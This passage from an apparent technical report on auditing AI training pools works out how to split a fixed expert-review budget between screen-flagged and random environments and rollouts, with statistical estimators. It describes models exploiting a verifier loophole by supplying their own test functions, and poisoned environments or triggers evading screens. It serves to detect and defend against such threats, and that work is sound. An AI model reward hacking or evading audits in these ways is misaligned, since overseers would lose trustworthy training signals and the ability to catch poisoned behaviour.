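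An audit can find enough to reject a run without finding enough to repair it. In one test, Xia and colleagues planted three alterations in a run, and the auditor randomly selected ten steps to check. It found one alteration, a false report, on the eighth check and stopped. Another was in the selected steps it had not yet checked, and the third was outside the sample.

A developer can likewise stop training and start a different search once the first poisoned environment is confirmed. Experts then know one technique and perhaps the supplier. Software can search the whole training set for the same trigger, package change or build script, and experts can review everything from that supplier. This could find many of the remaining poisoned environments if they share a technique or supplier with the first, but it wouldn't help with a second attack that shares neither.

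## Dividing a fixed budget between flagged and random reviews

An auditor with a fixed number of expert reviews must decide whether a screen is worth using and how to divide the reviews between flagged environments and a random sample of cleared ones.

### When a cascade is cheaper than random review

Suppose the screen costs c₁ per environment, an expert review costs c₂, and a share π of the environments is poisoned. A uniform random review finds poison with probability πh, so each find costs c₂/(πh) on average. In a cascade, the auditor pays c₁ to screen each environment and an average of F × c₂ to review the flags. That spending finds poison with probability πsh. The cascade is therefore cheaper per find when

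(c₁ + F × c₂) / (π × s × h) < c₂ / (π × h)

which simplifies to

c₁/c₂ + F < s

The share of poisoned environments cancels out. So does h, provided that experts recognise poison equally well in both kinds of review.

Rajan's checks cost 29 cents per task, compared with about $200 for a two-hour review. That makes c₁/c₂ about 0.0015, so whether the cascade is worth its cost depends almost entirely on the flag rate. The next table applies flag rates from published audits to the example pool of 10,000 environments, 20 of them poisoned. All columns assume s = 0.7 and h = 0.8, and the last also assumes that experts do up to 600 reviews, all of flagged environments.

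| Flag rate | Source of the rate | Cost per find, as a share of random review | Detection probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Assumed | 7% | More than 99.9% |
| 7% | Dan and colleagues, audit of failed attempts | 11% | More than 99.9% |
| 27% | Dan and colleagues, both final audits | 39% | 93% |
| 39% | OpenAI, automated filter | 56% | 83% |
| 53% | Dan and colleagues, second round | 76% | 73% |

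Uniform random review gives 63%, so a screen that flags half the pool adds little. It would cut the cost per find by only 47% if it caught all the poison, and would cost more than random review if it caught half (s = 0.5). Repeated reviews can also use up the saving. OpenAI's audit had five engineers review each flagged task, which took 1,430 reviews, nearly twice as many as reviewing every task once.

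The high flag rates in these audits partly reflect how many tasks were defective. OpenAI's engineers judged 249 tasks broken, and no filter could find them all while flagging only 5% of the benchmark. Poisoned tasks are presumably much rarer, so nearly all the flags in a search for them would be false alarms. An auditor who reuses a screen for ordinary defects will fill the experts' queue with tasks that have loose tests or unclear instructions. A separate screen for signs of tampering could flag far fewer tasks, but its sensitivity would have to be measured separately.

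The rule also assumes that experts review every flag. If they have time for only some, the auditor still pays to screen the whole pool. At 29 cents each, screening 10,000 environments costs $2,900, as much as about 15 of the 600 reviews. Screening them with an agent that attacks each task for $1.50 would cost $15,000, as much as 75 reviews.

### How to split 600 reviews

The table below shows the probability of catching at least one poisoned environment at h = 0.8. It uses the screen from the previous section, which wrongly flags 5% of clean environments. In the columns for s = 0, the screen misses every poisoned environment. In the last row, all 600 reviews come from the whole pool.

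| Flagged reviews | Random reviews | 20 poisoned, s = 0.7 | 20 poisoned, s = 0.3 | 20 poisoned, s = 0 | 1 poisoned, s = 0.7 | 1 poisoned, s = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100 | More than 99.9% | 99.6% | 16% | 56% | 0.8% |
| 400 | 200 | More than 99.9% | 98.9% | 29% | 45% | 1.7% |
| 300 | 300 | More than 99.9% | 97.0% | 40% | 34% | 2.5% |
| 200 | 400 | 99.4% | 92% | 50% | 23% | 3.4% |
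| 100 | 500 | 93% | 80% | 58% | 12% | 4.2% |
| Uniform | 600 | 63% | 63% | 63% | 5% | 5% |

With 20 poisoned environments, random reviews protect against a failed screen and reduce detection only slightly if the screen works. Suppose the auditor moves from 400 reviews of flagged environments and 200 of cleared ones to 200 flagged and 400 cleared. If the screen works, the detection probability falls by about half a percentage point, because the auditor still has many chances to find one of the 20 among the flagged environments. If all the poison evades the screen, the probability rises by 21 points.

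With one poisoned environment, the same move lowers the detection probability by 22 points if the screen works and raises it by less than 2 if it doesn't. The flagged queue contains at most one poisoned environment, so each review taken from it lowers the detection probability roughly in proportion. The random sample is too small to make up the loss.

The choice therefore depends on how likely the auditor thinks complete evasion is. With 20 poisoned environments, the 200/400 split has the higher overall detection probability if the chance of evasion is more than about 3%. With one poisoned environment, that chance must exceed 93%. Uniform review beats the 200/400 split with 20 poisoned environments only if the chance of evasion is above about 74%.

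A 3% chance of evasion is plausible. In the earlier example, the screen never flags three of the ten tampering techniques, so an attacker who picks one at random evades it 30% of the time. The 400/200 split then has about a 79% chance of detecting the attack, and the 200/400 split has about an 85% chance.

The figures above assume 600 reviews at two hours each, or 1,200 hours. At the middle estimate of six hours for a poison review, the same hours allow only 200. Splitting those evenly between flagged and random reviews gives a 91% chance of catching at least one of 20 poisoned environments at s = 0.7, and a 16% chance if all of them evade the screen. Uniform review gives 28% in both cases. With 200 reviews, an auditor can't have strong protection against both kinds of attack.

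### Estimating a defect rate needs a different split

An auditor may also want to know what share of the pool has ordinary defects, for example to decide whether to reject a supplier's delivery. Survey statisticians worked out how to divide a sample for this purpose long ago. Neyman (1934), in *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method*, treated sampling from strata, which are groups that together make up the population. His allocation gives each stratum a share of the n observations in proportion to its size N and its standard deviation σ:

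nⱼ = n × Nⱼσⱼ / (N₁σ₁ + N₂σ₂ + …)

For a verdict of defective or sound, σ = √(p(1 − p)), where p is the defective share of the stratum. If 60% of 500 flagged environments and 10% of 9,500 cleared ones are defective, the products Nσ are about 245 and 2,850, so 48 of the 600 reviews should go to flagged environments and 552 to cleared ones. The flagged group is only 5% of the pool, so measuring its defect rate more precisely does little to improve the estimate for the whole pool.

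This is nearly the opposite of the best split for catching poison when the screen works. In this example, 12.5% of the pool is defective, and the next table gives the 95% margin of error around that rate.

| Flagged reviews | Random reviews | Margin of error, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | 552 | 2.5 |
| 200 | 400 | 2.8 |
| 400 | 200 | 4.0 |
| Uniform | 600 | 2.6 |

Small departures from the optimal split barely change the variance of the estimate, according to *Optimal dynamic sample allocation among strata*. An auditor who wants both to estimate the defect rate and to have a good chance of catching poison can therefore choose a split such as 200/400 without losing much on either.

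Statisticians have also asked how many items the cheap check should cover. Neyman later presented a theory of double sampling, according to *Paradigms in Statistical Inference for Finite Populations*. This method, also called two-phase sampling, uses a cheap measurement on a large sample to guide an expensive one on a smaller sample. *Some Stratified Sampling Plans in Replicated Designs* (1959) describes both plans that classify every item before sampling and plans that classify only the sampled items.

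For a given total cost, the standard result for double sampling with strata is:

items screened / items reviewed = √[(B × c₂) / (A × c₁)]

A is the square of the size-weighted average of σ across strata, and measures the variation that only expert review can resolve. B is the variance of the defect rate between strata, and measures how well the screen separates sound environments from defective ones. In the example, A is about 0.096 and B about 0.012. At 29 cents per screening and $200 per review, the best ratio is about nine screened environments per review, or roughly 5,500 for 600 reviews. Someone who only wants the defect rate could therefore leave nearly half the pool unscreened, but a search for poison should screen all of it, because unscreened environments can't be flagged.

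### Weighting the results

A mixed sample gives the wrong defect rate if the auditor simply counts. Suppose experts find defects in 240 of 400 flagged environments and 20 of 200 cleared ones. That is 260 of 600, or 43%, but the sample contains far too many flagged environments. Inverse-probability weighting, which Horvitz and Thompson published in 1952, corrects this by dividing each result by the item's chance of review. A flagged environment had a chance of 400/500 and counts as 1.25 environments, while a cleared one had a chance of 200/9,500 and counts as 47.5:

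240 × 1.25 + 20 × 47.5 = 1,250 defective environments, or 12.5%

The estimate is unbiased regardless of the screen's quality, as long as every environment has a known, nonzero chance of review and the experts are right. An auditor who reviews only flagged environments can't use it, because cleared ones are never reviewed.

Large weights make the estimate unstable, as *Don't Match the Noise* (2026) warns for audits in which some items have a small chance of selection. Here each defect found in a cleared environment adds 47.5 to the estimated total. With 20 such defects, chance variation largely evens out, but if only one cleared environment were poisoned, the estimated total of poisoned environments would be either zero or about 48, depending on whether the random review found it.

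Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, study an estimator that reduces this problem by starting from a prediction for every item:

estimated rate = average of [m + (R/φ) × (y − m)]

For each item, m is the predicted chance that the verdict is positive, y is the expert's verdict and φ is the item's chance of being reviewed. R is 1 if an expert reviewed the item and 0 otherwise, so unreviewed items contribute only their prediction. Bad predictions make the corrections larger and widen the margin of error, but they don't bias the result.

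Ameur and colleagues compared this with the shortcut of measuring a model judge's error rates once and using them to correct its verdicts everywhere. In a partly simulated test with four agents, the shortcut was wrong by up to 24.5 percentage points and never ranked all four correctly in 250 repetitions. The estimator with random audits had a bias below 0.3 points. The shortcut failed because the judge's accuracy depended on the kind of rollout, and the agents produced different kinds. An auditor who measures s on one supplier's environments and applies it to another's risks the same error.

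Their method also chooses φ by Neyman's allocation, using estimates from a random pilot and giving every item a minimum chance of review. The gain was small in simulations, where uniform auditing had about 8% more variance than the ideal allocation. The pilot method was no better than uniform auditing at 20,000 items and came within 2% of the ideal only at 500,000. For a pool of 10,000 environments, a simple split fixed in advance is probably good enough.

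Auditors should also decide in advance when to stop. Ameur and colleagues simulated audits in which someone recalculated an ordinary 95% confidence interval after every item, up to 3,000 items. The interval contained the true rate at every check in only 53.5% of the simulated audits. An interval built for repeated checking did so in 99.5%, but it was wider. Its guarantee holds only if tasks are drawn independently, so it suits fresh rollouts from a fixed model better than a sample from a small, fixed pool.

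### Why rollouts need a third tier

Rollouts are so numerous that even a selective screen flags more than experts can read. As calculated earlier, flagging 1% of the example pool's 3.2 million rollouts leaves experts with 16,000 hours of reading. With 1,200 hours, they could read 2,400 of the 32,000 flagged rollouts, or 7.5%. At s = 0.7 and h = 0.8, the audit's probability of catching a given bad rollout would be only 0.7 × 0.075 × 0.8, or about 4%.

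A second model can screen flagged rollouts before experts review them. In the example below, a cheap judge reads only the submitted code, the second model reads the full record of each rollout the judge flags, and experts read the rollouts that remain. The unit costs come from the earlier section on screens, and the pass rates are assumptions.

| Tier | Rollouts | Cost each | Total cost | Share passed on |
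|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model reads the submitted code | 3.2 million | $0.06 | $192,000 | 1% |
| Model reads the full rollout | 32,000 | $1.50 | $48,000 | 5% |
| Expert reads for 30 minutes | 1,600 | $50 | $80,000 | – |

If the second model forwards 80% of the bad rollouts it receives, the catch probability rises to 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 45%. That is more than ten times the probability without the second model, and the experts need only 800 of their 1,200 hours. The extra tier also meets the break-even rule, because 1.50/50 + 0.05 = 0.08, far below its assumed sensitivity of 0.8.

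A reviewer may need more than half an hour to recognise poison in a long rollout. If each review took 3.5 hours, 1,200 hours would cover about 340 rollouts, so the second model could forward only about 1% of the flags. A stricter cutoff would probably also lower the model's sensitivity.

The judges may also do worse on long rollouts. Ameur and colleagues cite an earlier analysis in which three model judges grading web agents recognised 84% to 88% of successful attempts among the shortest third of rollouts, but only 18% to 48% among the longest. Length may not be the cause, and recognising success is a different task from recognising poison. Even so, an auditor should measure s separately for long rollouts.

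The cheapest tier is now the most expensive part of the audit, at $192,000 compared with $120,000 for 1,200 expert hours. Since rollouts from the same environment share its flaws, the auditor could use double sampling and screen 32 of each environment's 320 rollouts, which would reduce the tier's total cost to $19,200. This would catch most flaws that show up often, but it could easily miss a trigger that appears in only one or two rollouts.

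The remaining 400 expert hours cover 800 random rollouts. Suppose 20 environments are poisoned, the screens miss all of them, and the poison is visible in every rollout from those environments. Then 0.2% of all rollouts are bad, and the random reviews have about a 72% chance of catching at least one. If the poison has a rare trigger and appears in only one in a hundred of those environments' rollouts, the chance falls to about 1.3%.

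### Using audits to suppress hacking during training

During training, a small audit budget can do much more than these detection probabilities suggest if the auditor uses the results to change the rewards. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, tested how best to spend such a budget, auditing with a strong automatic verifier instead of an expert. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on LeetCode programming problems, with 16 responses to each. The weak verifier had a loophole that let a response supply its own test function, while the strong verifier ran the real tests.

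All runs began from a model that already exploited the loophole in about a quarter of its rollouts. In the main comparison, the strong verifier checked a third of the responses that passed the weak verifier, and the hacks it caught received a penalty. The next table shows the share of rollouts that were hacks in the last 10 of 40 training steps, over three runs of each audited method.

| Responses checked | Hacks |
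|---|---|
| None | 53% |
| Single responses at random | 46% to 56% |
| Whole groups at random | 36% to 52% |
| Whole groups, fewest passes first | Near zero |

A group here is the set of responses to one problem. Starting audits with the groups that had the fewest passes removed nearly all hacking within about ten steps and used about half as many checks as the random methods. The budget was a fraction of the passing responses, so the number of checks fell as hacks disappeared.

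The order matters because of how training computes advantages. If k of the K responses in a group pass, each passing response has an advantage of:

√[(K − 1)(K − k) / (K × k)]

With K = 16 responses per group, a hack that is the only pass in its group has an advantage of 3.75. The advantage falls to about 1.7 with four passes and about 0.6 with twelve. Training therefore reinforces an uncaught hack most strongly when few other responses pass, so checking low-pass groups prevents the most harm. These groups also contained more hacks per pass. In the first five steps, 55% to 63% of checks on low-pass groups found a hack, compared with 44% to 46% of checks on random groups.

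The size of the penalty was just as important. An ordinary failure received a reward of 0.5 and a pass received 3.5. If every pass in a group is a hack and the auditor lowers each one's reward to 0.5, all 16 responses have the same reward and the group has no effect on training. A reward of −2.5, as far below 0.5 as 3.5 is above it, reverses the advantages and trains the model away from the hack. In runs that audited the eight groups with the fewest passes at each step, hacking was 46% when detected hacks received the ordinary failure reward and 0.04% when they received −2.5.

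Checking 20% of the passing responses was enough to suppress hacking, but at 10% the hacking rate stayed above 40% because the penalties did not outweigh the rewards from uncaught hacks. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) describes the same condition mathematically and tests a different correction on a small model that rewrites digits. Without audits, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct. Auditing a quarter of the accepted answers raised the share of correct answers to 95.2%.

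Weighting gives an unbiased estimate of the defect rate but can be a disadvantage in training. On a second task, an arithmetic puzzle, Li and colleagues compared their low-pass method with random audits that used inverse-probability weights. Both suppressed hacking, but the model trained with weights solved 6 to 12 percentage points fewer new problems. A full audit did about as well as the low-pass method, so the loss came from the noise of the weighted corrections and how the audits were allocated. Li and colleagues contrast their method with a proposal by Sakib and colleagues to favour groups with more passes, which makes estimates of the training signal less variable. As with environments, which items are best to check depends on whether the goal is to estimate a quantity or to stop a behaviour.

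Suppressing a hack is easier than certifying that a pool of environments contains no poison. All the responses come from one model, so penalizing one hack also makes similar unaudited hacks less likely, and the audit can succeed even if it misses most hacks. But finding one poisoned environment has no effect on the others, and any that remain in the pool can still affect the model's training.

Low-pass auditing could also miss poisoned tasks. In the certificate tasks from Roesner and Kohno's experiment, a model that has learned to switch off certificate verification might pass every time, which would put those groups last in the queue. A stronger set of tests written by the same attacker would accept the insecure code too. Li and colleagues assume that the strong verifier is reliable and warn that training would push a model towards any blind spot in the verifier. Moya and colleagues also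 prove that the training record alone can't reveal that a verifier accepts wrong answers, because the record would look the same if those answers were correct.

Experts could not easily replace the strong verifier either. One of Li and colleagues' runs on the arithmetic puzzle had a budget of 1,498 checks over 40 steps of 256 responses each. At half an hour per check, experts would need about 750 hours, and training would have to wait for their verdicts at every step. It is also unclear whether hacking would return in a longer run, because the experiments covered two tasks, small models and short runs that began after hacking had emerged.

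### The order of decisions and what to report

An auditor who wants to certify a pool can make the decisions in this order:

1. Choose the smallest attack the audit should detect, such as 20 poisoned environments, and estimate how many hours a review takes.
2. Run the screen on the whole pool to measure F, and use planted defects to estimate s and h.
3. Check whether c₁/c₂ + F is below the lower end of the confidence interval for s. If it isn't, tighten the cutoff, add a tier or use uniform random review.
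4. Set the number of random reviews according to the protection needed if the poison evades the screen. For a 50% chance of catching at least one of 20, the example pool needs about 400.
5. Spend the remaining reviews on flagged environments. If too few remain for the required detection probability when the screen works, increase the budget or accept a larger minimum attack.
6. Freeze the environments, then draw both samples at random.

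The auditor should record the cutoff and the split before drawing the random sample. Xia and colleagues' protocol for auditing fine-tuning does this before training starts. It also takes its random numbers from a public source that publishes them only after the company has sealed its records, so the company can't predict which items the auditor will check.

The audit report should then give enough detail for a reader to recalculate the result. The table shows how the report could present this detail for the example pool, using the estimates of s and h from the earlier example of 50 planted defects.

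| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Flag rate, F | 5.1%, or 513 of 10,000 environments |
| Screen sensitivity, s, and its basis | 0.7, from 35 of 50 planted defects (95% interval 56% to 81%), with results for each technique |
| Reviewer sensitivity, h, and its basis | 0.8, from 28 of 35 flagged plants (95% interval 64% to 90%) |
| Flagged environments reviewed | 200 of 513, chosen at random |
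| Random reviews | 400 of 9,487 cleared environments |
| Detection probability if the screen works as measured | 99.4% for 20 poisoned environments, 23% for one |
| Detection probability if all poison evades the screen | 50% for 20 poisoned environments, 3% for one |
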